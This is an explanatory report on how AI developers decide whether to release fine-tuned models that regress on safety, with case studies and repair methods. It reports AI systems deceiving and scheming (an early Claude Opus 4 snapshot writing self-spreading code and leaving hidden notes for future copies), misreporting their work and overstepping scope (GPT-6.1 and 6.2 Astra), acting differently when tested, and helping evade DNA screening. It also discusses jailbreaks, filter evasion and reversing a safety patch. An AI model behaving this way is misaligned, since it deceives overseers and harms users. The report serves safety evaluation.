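Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has several of these roles. The officer approves releases, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of violations. Anthropic partly makes up for this by letting staff report violations to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. Reports can be anonymous, and the board receives a summary every quarter. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The August Risk Report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's model, which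 may catch mistakes but isn't an independent check.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company has kept these roles separate. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded in July 2026 its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Every company will sometimes want to release a candidate that narrowly fails. An exception is easier to defend if the approver records it before the release, including:

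- the limit that the candidate exceeded, and by how much;
- who asked for the exception, who approved it and who objected;
- the reason, and any added safeguard;
- the date when the exception ends.

The company should also add up its exceptions. If it promoted 20 candidates in a year and eight of them each exceeded the tolerance by half a point, either the tolerance was too strict or the approver was too lenient. If all eight were successive versions of the same deployed model, the exceptions alone could have added four points to its attack success rate.

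A hard limit shouldn't have exceptions of this kind. If the company thinks the limit is wrong, it should change the rule for all candidates, with approval from someone more senior than the usual approver. Anthropic's process for changing its policy is similar. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and Anthropic publishes a list of what changed.

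Records are useful only if they describe the model that the company released. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that checks signed records of a model's training data, code and tests. Each record includes a digest, a short string calculated from the model's exact files, so nobody can test one checkpoint and release another under the same approval. The gate allows the model, blocks it, or quarantines it if the evidence is incomplete, and logs each decision. They also plan to measure how often people make exceptions.

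The proposal has no experimental results yet. It mainly protects against tampered files and false records, and it acknowledges that such checks can miss harmful behaviour hidden in a model's weights. A signed record can prove that the support candidate is the model that scored 6% under attack, but the approver still has to decide whether 6% is acceptable.

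## Four documented decisions on mixed results

Developers seldom publish enough about a release decision for outsiders to follow the reasoning, but in four cases from 2025 and 2026 they published at least part of it. OpenAI released an update and withdrew it within days, Google released a model whose automated safety scores had worsened, Anthropic repaired a model before releasing it, and OpenAI shelved a model.

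In these cases, developers use "safety" to cover two kinds of loss. An adversarial loss appears when someone tries to make the model do harm, as the attackers do in the support example. A behavioural loss appears in ordinary use, when the model flatters, misleads or oversteps without anyone asking it to. Testing with only hostile prompts or only ordinary conversations will usually miss one of them.

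### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT by testing many small training changes separately and combining the promising ones into a single candidate. The April 2025 candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user, and newer data. It then went through OpenAI's launch review.

| Stage | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April candidate |
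|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Whether replies felt helpful, respectful and in line with OpenAI's published principles | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
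| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

For models that might advance the frontier, OpenAI also tests for severe risks such as help with bioweapons. It red-teams those models, as well as risky new products, by having people attack them to find weaknesses.

The model behaved worse, flattering ordinary users and encouraging their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's staff had discussed this tendency to please, called sycophancy, for some time, and some researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of that research had become a release test, and nobody had asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had tests for deception and false statements, but it used them mostly to track progress, not to block a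 launch.

OpenAI launched the update because trial users liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night, the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but worked badly together. One change used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not reveal this combined effect, so a release gate has to test the final model for every behaviour that any of the changes might affect.

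The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up would probably do well on that test whether or not its answers were good. The support team could make the same mistake by training on customer ratings and then using them to compare models. Customers tend to like an assistant that grants refunds, so both steps would favor a candidate that granted forbidden ones. At least one measure used in the release decision should be something that training has not rewarded.

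Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them well. It planned a trial stage for users who want to give feedback before a launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this one because it expected users to notice little.

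The testers were right in this case, but OpenAI's account doesn't include how often testers had felt uneasy about harmless updates. If they felt that way about every second update, blocking on unease alone would stop half of all updates. A less drastic response would have been to hold the candidate for a few days, ask the uneasy testers for examples and build a small test from them. The delay would have done little harm, since the existing GPT-4o was good enough for OpenAI to go back to.

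### Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2025

Gemini 2.5 Flash was a new generation of model rather than a fine-tuned copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the case is evidence of how a developer weighs losses but not of how fine-tuning causes them. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports that the score rose from 60.1% to 82.8% on a set of hard science questions and from 27.5% to 72.0% on competition mathematics. The comparison somewhat favours the new model because it could reason at length before answering, while Google tested the old one without such reasoning. On short factual questions, the score fell from 29.9% to 26.9%.

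Google also published automated safety results for the April 2025 preview and for the version it made generally available by June. The table shows each version's changes from Gemini 2.0 Flash in percentage points.

| Measure | Preview | General availability |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +30.1 | +33.5 |
| Tone of refusals (higher is better) | +10.1 | +12.7 |
| Policy violations, text | +4.1 | +8.7 |
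| Policy violations, several languages | −0.5 | +1.6 |
| Policy violations, images with text answers | +9.6 | +12.9 |

The card gives no starting rates, so text violations might have risen from 1% to 9.7% or from 30% to 38.7%, a much smaller relative increase.

It is unclear how much of this loss was adversarial. The tests measure how often answers break Google's content policies, which cover subjects such as hate speech, dangerous content and harassment. Google traced the genuine violations mainly to explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, often for creative work such as historical fiction. Someone who openly asks for forbidden content is misusing the model, but not making an adversarial attack. Google also had specialists and automated programs attack the model, but the card doesn't include the results.

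Google released both versions. It said that automated safety results vary and that its reviewers had found the losses to be "overwhelmingly" false positives or not egregious. It also said that separate held-out tests showed safety similar to the old model's, and that newer models are more willing to answer prompts that older ones may have wrongly refused.

Random variation is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because violations rose on both the text and image tests in the preview and rose further on both in the final version. The two versions are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same result from two separate models would be.

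The manual review is better evidence, because a more willing model can set off more false alarms without doing more harm. But reviewers need to read the flagged answers of both models to show that this happened. Suppose the support team's judge flags 30 of the incumbent's answers to 1,000 hostile prompts and 60 of the candidate's, and reviewers find that 40 of the candidate's 60 are false alarms. If 20 of the incumbent's 30 are false alarms too, confirmed failures have still doubled, from 10 to 20. Google's card doesn't give the number of false alarms for either model.

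"Overwhelmingly" could also be true with a few serious violations. If Google's text test had 2,000 prompts, a rise of 8.7 points would mean 174 more violations. If 97% of those were false alarms or mild, about five serious ones would remain. A company could reasonably accept five crude passages of fiction, but not five answers that helped someone hurt a child. Google did say it had looked for dangerous material, and it labelled the losses non-egregious. That label would be more persuasive if the card defined "egregious" and Google had set the definition before the test.

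Google's strongest evidence came from what it calls assurance evaluations. Evaluators outside the team that develops the model run these tests. They share general findings with the developers but withhold the prompts so that nobody can train the model to pass. Google DeepMind's internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the results and makes the release decision. The evaluators found that the new model performed similarly to Gemini 2.0 Flash on content safety, including child safety.

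This arrangement protects against several of the problems with reused test sets and interested testers. Its weakness is the word "similar", because the card gives neither a tolerance nor the number of prompts. Suppose the two models behaved differently on 10% of the prompts and had equal violation rates overall. The upper bound on the true loss would then be

1.645 × √(0.10 / n)

where n is the number of prompts. With 300 prompts, the bound is 3.0 points, and with 3,000 it is 0.95 points. Both results would look "similar", but only the larger test would satisfy a tolerance of one point.

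To assess the weaker model for catastrophic risks, Google relied on its tests of the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which had not reached any of the company's critical capability levels. Those tests are a sensible way to estimate the upper limit of the weaker model's capabilities, but they don't measure how easily an attacker could make it use those capabilities.

Google's decision may well have been right. The rise is consistent with a model that refuses less and an automatic judge that flags too many responses, and the independent tests also suggest this explanation. But the card gives no figure for wrong refusals, so readers can't tell how much helpfulness Google gained. Its list of known safety limitations focuses on the model's sometimes "preachy" tone, although tone had improved and policy violations had not.

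In the card, Google compared both the preview and the final version with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a practice worth copying. If it had compared the final version only with the preview, the rise in text violations would have looked like 4.6 points instead of 8.7.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its most capable model at the time, with particular strength in coding and long tasks. The system card describes faults in checkpoints of the model.

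Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot of the model. In scenarios designed to provoke deception, the model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it publicly or internally. Among other things, it tried to write self-spreading code and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

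Anthropic's own testers found that early snapshots were too willing to follow harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model before users talk to it. This was an adversarial loss, with the writer of the instructions as the attacker, while the scheming was mainly behavioural. The two may be connected, because Apollo's scenarios give the model a goal in its instructions, and an overly obedient model might go to greater lengths to reach it.

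Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out a fine-tuning dataset meant to teach the model to resist harmful system prompts. It corrected the training, judged the released version much improved, and launched it with stricter protections against misuse than it had used for earlier models.

Because the missing data was a mistake, Anthropic didn't have to choose between capability and safety. A team whose candidate has become less safe should check what went into the training run before assuming that it faces a trade-off. But the repair also meant that Apollo's advice applied to weights that Anthropic never released, so it didn't establish whether the final model was safe to release. The best way to check a model after such a repair is to have the same evaluator run the same tests on the final weights.

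### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, it was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. It was also less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which seems to mean giving up or cutting corners when a task gets hard.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI had described Astra as better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so the new model was worse in an area where OpenAI had recently claimed an improvement.

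Both losses were behavioural, since they could harm a user who had made a legitimate request. Jain did not mention any change in the model's resistance to attacks.

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release the model. Jain said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and not getting lazy when a task becomes difficult.

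In the support example, suppose the refund system returns an error. A lazy model tells the customer to try again tomorrow, while an overreaching one finds an employee's password in an old ticket and uses it to issue the refund. To check whether reducing one fault increases the other, the team could test both models on tickets where the difficult next step is allowed and on others where it is forbidden. If the candidate persists more on both, it has become bolder in general. If it oversteps more on forbidden tickets but is no more persistent on permitted ones, its judgement has become worse and there is no trade-off.

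The trade-off doesn't explain the dishonest reports as easily, because a model can work persistently and still report its work truthfully. Training might encourage both faults if the graders rewarded finished tasks and relied partly on the model's own reports to judge what it had finished, but OpenAI has not said that this happened.

The decision had a commercial cost, because OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products. But OpenAI had unusually strong reasons not to release a model that ignored limits. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and probed other organisations' websites, and it had just paused training of its most capable models. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI would have made the same choice without these events.

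Outsiders had little information with which to judge the decision. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) describes the fault more bluntly than Jain's statement does. Leaving a failed step out of a summary is different from claiming to have run a test that never took place, and the public statements don't make clear how often the model did either. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

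### What OpenAI released next

Four weeks later, OpenAI published safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model with the same version number. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) and deceptive interactions with users.

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI aimed it at complex professional work, such as building financial models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with less generated text.

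Before the launch, an outside tester found that this candidate was less robust to adversarial use. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received access on 26 October and described its tests in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One test asks a model to get around the checks that DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders. With OpenAI's external biology classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but the first GPT-6.2 variant refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped, and SecureBio warned that a user could apply such help to a harmful sequence.

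The model's skill in biology had hardly changed. It scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a virology test. With all its biological safeguards removed, it scored 69.8% on the DNA test, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra. A developer that repeated its attack tests only after a rise in dangerous capabilities might have missed the loss of refusals.

SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October. On 6 November, OpenAI supplied updated versions, and the one without classifiers again refused every request in the test. In the versions with full production safeguards, the classifiers had blocked every request throughout. SecureBio argues that the fault still mattered, because an attacker might get past the classifiers and because OpenAI switches some of them off for trusted customers. For example, if a jailbreak got 5% of requests past the classifiers and the model refused only 2.1%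 of those, about 4.9% of the original requests would succeed, compared with none if the model refused them all.

The repair was quick, but the evidence that it worked comes from the same test that exposed the fault. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily fix the cause. Testing the model on new requests with the same dangerous purpose would be a better check.

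There was another sign of weaker resistance besides the biology test. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account that it adjusted the point at which both new models refuse high-risk requests after it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance". He considers the problem partly fixed.

OpenAI also reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. That resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", so the company evidently considered the problem important enough to test separately. The fault may have been milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have decided to tolerate it when the model stayed within scope. OpenAI has not published a limit on dishonest reporting,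 so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or whether OpenAI changed the standard.

According to the same account, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will misbehave more often in use than in testing, so similar alignment test scores are weaker evidence of similar behaviour than they would have been for an earlier model.

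### How the decisions compare

| Model | What prevailed | Limit published beforehand | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Trial users' reactions, over testers' unease | None for sycophancy | The order of events, but no sycophancy scores |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Manual review and held-out tests, over automated scores | None in the model card | The size of the changes, but not the starting rates or the review |
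| Claude Opus 4 | Warnings from Apollo and Anthropic's own testers, until the repair | None for deception in the system card | Summaries of the faults and the repair |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal alignment tests, over capability gains and a planned launch | A "bar" without a public figure | OpenAI's statements |

The decision on the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra is the closest of the four to the support company's problem, though it isn't an exact match. Its adversarial loss is also the best documented, because an outside organisation measured it and published the figures and dates. The other losses were behavioural, a mixture of behavioural and adversarial, or found by tests that didn't separate attacks from open requests.

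A non-inferiority test would have helped in only some of these cases. It would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, since nobody was measuring sycophancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash would have failed such a test on the automated scores unless the tolerance was very wide, and Google would have needed human labels for both models to show that the true loss was smaller. For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had measured the right behaviours and acted on the results, but outsiders don't know the limit or the numbers.

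The cases don't support simply preferring human judgement to automated scores. OpenAI's testers were right about GPT-4o and the measurements were wrong. At Google, the reviewers who discounted the automated scores were probably right too, but their assessment was the favourable one. Both developers had conflicting evidence and followed the favourable part. Google had a much better reason to do this, because it investigated the bad result and had independent tests to compare it with, while OpenAI launched without finding out what its testers had noticed.

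The support team could base a rule on that difference before its next test. If one result favoured release and another counted against it, the team would hold the candidate until someone had explained the bad result with evidence collected for that purpose. If flagged answers rose, people would label both models' answers blind. If a tester felt vaguely uneasy, the team would try a few dozen new prompts aimed at whatever the tester noticed.

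## What to do with a variant that fails the gate

When the support candidate fails the gate, the incumbent stays in service, so the team has time to find out why. The team may be able to repair the candidate, add protections around it, or release it to fewer people. It may also find that the test was misleading, or that the candidate isn't worth more work. The best choice depends mostly on why the candidate failed.

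### Finding the cause

It makes sense to start with quick checks. A team can repeat a test in hours, while retraining often takes days and can't fix a loss that is only a measurement error.

| Check | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the attack test on both models | The rise disappears | Chance, or a mistake in the first test |
| Have people label both models' answers | Many of the candidate's flagged answers are harmless | The judge misreads the candidate's new style |
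| Train again with other random seeds | Only this run lost safety | An unlucky run |
| | Every run lost safety | The data, the reward or the training settings |
| Test earlier checkpoints | The loss appears late | Too much training |
| | The loss appears suddenly | A few bad examples, or updates that are too large |
| Remove one part of the data or reward at a time | The loss disappears without one part | That part of the data or reward |

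The repeat test should use new hostile prompts of the same kinds, because the old ones can't show whether the first sample was unlucky. The team should also check for setup differences, such as a filter that ran on only one of the models. If the rise disappears, the candidate still has to pass the full gate on fresh data, because the first result still counts as evidence.

When a variant fails the gate, the judge is especially worth checking. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, used three language models to judge 275,966 answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. A change that improved safety according to the majority could appear to reduce it when the researchers relied on a single judge, so a team with only one judge could spend weeks repairing a model that had become safer.

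If every training seed produces the safety loss, the team can test the saved checkpoints to find when it began. Four tests are enough for 16 checkpoints if the loss persists once it appears. The team tests the eighth, then the fourth or the twelfth, and keeps halving the range. Suppose the tenth checkpoint has a task score of 77 and an attack success rate of 3.5%. The rest of the training added one task point but caused most of the safety loss, so the tenth checkpoint is a better candidate than the last.

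Removing parts of the data takes more compute than any other check because each removal requires another training run, and preferably several. With four data sources and three seeds for each, the team needs 12 runs. The team should replace the removed examples with the same number of neutral ones. Otherwise the model also gets less training, which alone could reduce the loss.

If removing the refund transcripts cuts attack success to 3.2% and lowers the task score only from 78 to 77, the team can drop or rewrite them. If removing them also erases the whole eight-point gain, the skill and the weakness come from the same examples, and the team needs a different repair. If no single removal helps, several parts may be causing the weakness together, as OpenAI suspected with GPT-4o. The team can then remove parts in pairs, or train on each part alone.

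### Regularised fine-tuning

Regularised fine-tuning penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. A weak penalty may not protect safety, and a strong one can prevent the model from learning the task. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, try to avoid this problem by changing the strength of the penalty during training. They minimise

(1 − β) × task loss + β × distance from the starting model

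The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions. β rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the estimated risk of the training examples increases. The risk estimate comes either from a language model that reads answers or from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity before the model answers.

The researchers tested the method on five models with 3 to 8 billion weights. In the experiment closest to ordinary product work, they trained the models on school mathematics, then gave them 300 plainly harmful requests.

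| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, ordinary → regularised | Attack success, ordinary → regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 mini | 86.7% | 65.8% → 69.6% | 29.0% → 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 73.6% → 77.2% | 12.3% → 2.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72.6% | 62.8% → 65.5% | 10.7% → 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.2% | 74.1% → 78.5% | 14.3% → 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.7% | 66.6% → 70.2% | 14.0% → 13.3% |

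The method beat ordinary training on both measures in all five models, but four of the five still ended up less accurate than before training. A promotion gate would reject those four because their accuracy fell. The fifth, Qwen2.5 3B, gained 5.5 points in accuracy. Its attack success rate was 13.3%, compared with 8.7% before training in another of the paper's experiments. Goel and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and usefulness isn't fundamental, but these results don't establish that.

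The method looks more useful when a few bad examples may have got into the data. The researchers mixed harmful examples into ordinary instructions, so that they made up 1% to 9% of the training data. Attacks succeeded 63% to 95% of the time after ordinary training, and 1% to 9% of the time with the adaptive penalty. The penalty made the models' answers to ordinary instructions slightly worse. Their win rate, which measures how often a judge preferred their answers to a reference, was lower than with ordinary training in 21 of 25 comparisons, and about two points lower on average across all 25.

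The version with a language model as judge made training 17.5% slower, while the version with the small classifier did not slow it. Both roughly doubled peak memory. Storing the starting model's predictions in advance reduces the extra memory to between 5% and 25%, but the stored file grows with the training set. For 5,000 support answers of 500 tokens each and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the file would take up about 320 gigabytes.

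The paper's metrics don't include over-refusal, so the support team would have to measure that itself. It would also need a risk estimate that covers failures specific to support work, because a classifier trained on requests about weapons and hate speech probably won't flag a transcript in which an employee grants a forbidden refund.

### Adding safety examples

The team can also train on the new transcripts and examples of safe behaviour. Chen and colleagues' analysis suggests that this works best if the examples resemble the data that made the incumbent safe. If a safety dataset was left out by accident, as happened with Claude Opus 4, the obvious fix is to restore it.

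For the support model, the examples should come in pairs. In each pair, one customer asks for a refund the policy forbids, and another asks in similar words for one it allows. If the team adds only refusals, the model may learn to refuse refunds in general, and over-refusal would rise, as it did with candidate C.

Goel and colleagues compared their adaptive penalty with Lisa, an earlier method that alternates between safety data and task data and limits how far the weights move at each stage. The test was very harsh, with 20 passes through 300 harmful examples. Attacks succeeded about 97% of the time after ordinary training, 63% to 69% after Lisa, and 2% to 9% with the adaptive penalty. Lisa's safety examples therefore didn't compensate for entirely harmful data. The test doesn't show how well safety examples would work with mostly sound transcripts, and the paper's comparisons of task scores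 don't include Lisa. Alternating between two datasets also adds computing time, and developers have to tune how long each stage lasts and how far the weights may move.

### Blending the two models

If the candidate came from the incumbent, the team can average their weights:

blend = (1 − λ) × incumbent + λ × candidate

The blend is the incumbent when λ is 0 and the candidate when λ is 1. The team doesn't have to retrain anything, but it has to test every blend it considers.

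Suppose the task gain and the safety loss both grow in proportion to λ. The team would then have to set λ to one third to keep the support model's attack success rate at 4%, and the task score would be only 72.7. Blending is more valuable if the gain comes at a smaller λ than the loss. The team can check this by testing a few blends on development data.

Using a different λ for different parts of the network may also help. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example with two blocks of weights and eight slices, where one slice can lose at most one point. The full candidate gains 11.5 points on average but loses six on that slice. The best permitted blend gains 1.9 points with a single λ and 6.7 with a separate λ for each block, because the team can then use all of the harmless block and only part of the harmful one. Zhang and colleagues chose the numbers to make this possible, so the example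 isn't evidence that safety losses in real models are confined to a few layers.

Blending requires two models with matching layers and tokens. Even then, averaging two good models can produce a bad one. Zhang and colleagues' digit experiment did not certify any blended model, so it offers little guidance on how much safety a blended language model would recover.

### Patches applied after training

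A patch changes a finished model's weights directly, without further training. This suits a company that downloaded a fine-tuned model and doesn't have its training data. Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter starts from the original safety-trained model. The researchers record its internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v. For each weight matrix W that they patch, they add

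ΔW = λ × v × (vᵀW)

The patch increases the part of the layer's output along v by a fraction λ. In the main version, each layer has its own direction, and λ is 0.2 for the small models and 0.4 for the large ones. The researchers can use one patch for every model fine-tuned from the same original, and remove it if it causes trouble. For the small models, finding the directions took one to two minutes on one graphics processor.

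They tested the patch on public fine-tuned models from four families, using 15 benchmarks. The table converts their scores into failure rates, averaged over the fine-tuned models in each family.

| Original model | Fine-tuned models | Harmful answers | Wrong refusals | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 49.1% → 40.7% | 70.0% → 72.1% | 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | 35.3% → 31.8% | 73.7% → 75.6% | 22.0 → 22.6 |
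| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 34.0% → 32.8% | 68.7% → 73.1% | 23.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | 47.3% → 41.7% | 58.9% → 66.5% | 43.0 → 40.5 |

Harmful answers fell and wrong refusals rose in every family. In the two larger families, wrong refusals rose by more points than harmful answers fell. We can learn little from the general score about the smallest models, which were close to the bottom of the scale before the patch.

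The researchers also tested two alternatives to the new patch on the Llama 3.2 1B models. SafetyLock, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it answers, reduced harmful answers by 5.8 points but raised wrong refusals by 13.8. RESTA subtracts the weights of a deliberately unsafe version of a model from those of a safe one, then adds half of the difference to the fine-tuned model. It reduced harmful answers by 5.9 points and wrong refusals by 1.6, and lowered general ability by only half a point. The new patch reduced harmful answers more, by 8.5 points, but a support company that wants to avoid refusing honest customers might reasonably prefer RESTA.

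A patch can also make some models worse even when the average improves. Three of the eight Llama models scored lower overall with the patch. When the researchers recalculated the direction for one of them, using ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts, its overall change went from −1.8 to +0.5 points, and wrong refusals fell instead of rising. The choice of harmless prompts can therefore determine whether a patch is worth using.

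The evidence that the patch works is weaker than the table suggests. The test prompts came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to find the directions, and nobody tried to develop new attacks against the patched models. Some answers also got a different label even though their openings barely changed. The patch can also be misused, because someone can reverse its sign to weaken refusals.

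### External safeguards

The team can leave the candidate as it is and add an output filter to block harmful answers before they reach anyone. If the filter stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the support candidate's attack success rate falls from 6% to 0.6%.

That figure holds only if the filter works as well on the failures that fine-tuning added as on the old ones. Suppose the candidate has all the incumbent's failures, which make up three points of its 6%, and new failures make up the other three. The company built its filter from the incumbent's failures, so the filter stops 90% of those but only 20% of the new ones.

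| | Incumbent | Candidate, filter stops 90% of all failures | Candidate, filter stops 20% of new failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| With the filter | 0.3% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

The last column is 3 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.7. In that case, the candidate is nine times as easy to attack as the incumbent when both are behind the same filter. The two models have to be compared with the filter applied to both. A manager who compares the candidate's 0.6% with the incumbent's unfiltered 3% will conclude that the new model is safer, when the reduction comes entirely from the filter, which would protect the incumbent as well.

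The team should therefore collect the candidate's new failures and run the filter on those alone. If there are 60 and the filter stops 54, the measured share is 90%, but the true share could be as low as about 81%. Attackers will also start writing messages that get past the filter, so the team needs an adaptive test of the model and filter together.

Filters also block some legitimate requests. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of 100,000 such requests a month, 1,000 go unanswered. If the company needs the filter only because of the candidate, it should subtract those lost answers from the candidate's benefit.

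Limits on what the model can do, such as a cap on refunds, are often more reliable than filters. If the database gives the model only the logged-in customer's records, an attacker can't get it to look up someone else's address, however cleverly they word the request. These limits don't prevent insults or bad advice, so the company still needs a filter or a better model for those.

A candidate that passes only with a safeguard may run only with that safeguard. The approval should name the filter's version, and the team should repeat the attack test if anyone changes the filter. Otherwise a later engineer may switch off a slow filter, not knowing that the model fails 6% of the time without it.

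### Restricted access and GPT-6 Astra

Restricting access can reduce the number of attacks and the damage each one does, although it doesn't change the attack success rate. If the support company offers the candidate only to customers with verified accounts, attacks might fall from 10,000 a month to 500. At a 6% success rate, 30 would succeed each month instead of 600, and the company would know whose accounts they came from.

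OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 are a large-scale example, although Astra wasn't easier to attack than its predecessor. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The danger came from its capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. The 8.5% of requests it didn't refuse could therefore do far more harm than before.

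OpenAI released the model widely but restricted its most dangerous functions.

| Users | Access |
|---|---|
| A small group of testers | Advanced cybersecurity work |
| A limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme | Astra from 3 September |
| Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers | Astra in the following days |
| Accounts that OpenAI considered higher risk | Astra with a wider range of refusals |

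Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) gives the order of the rollout. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch the model could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, but OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits.

Daybreak gives approved security workers access to models with fewer refusals. It has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for more advanced work, including offensive tasks. Both tiers require proof of identity, continuous monitoring and a binding agreement, according to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, and from 1 September every account also needed a hardware security key. These conditions make misuse harder to commit and easier to trace, but an approved user can still misuse the model.

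The limits also made work harder for legitimate users. OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt harmless work, including tasks unrelated to security. Defenders already had this problem with earlier models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many of them were facing high refusal rates from the leading companies' models.

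OpenAI later widened access in steps. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that on 5 November it extended early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. It also released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research, to selected Red customers. In a test with deliberately easy but forbidden targets and no safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. Training a separate model for a small group let OpenAI offer the risky skill to the people who needed it without giving it to everyone.

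*Path to Astra* doesn't give a measurable condition for widening access. The support company should set one, along with an end date, before it starts a restricted release. For example, it might extend the candidate to all customers only after the repaired version passes the full gate, and withdraw it if that hasn't happened within three months. A month without incidents among verified customers isn't enough to justify wider access, because few of them will have tried to attack the model.

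### Promoting, holding or investigating

Sometimes the evidence is inconclusive, and the team has to decide whether more of it is worth paying for. Suppose that promoting the candidate is worth 10 units if its safety loss is within the tolerance, and costs 40 if it isn't. The team thinks there is a 70% chance that the loss is within the tolerance. The expected values are

promote now: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5

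hold: 0

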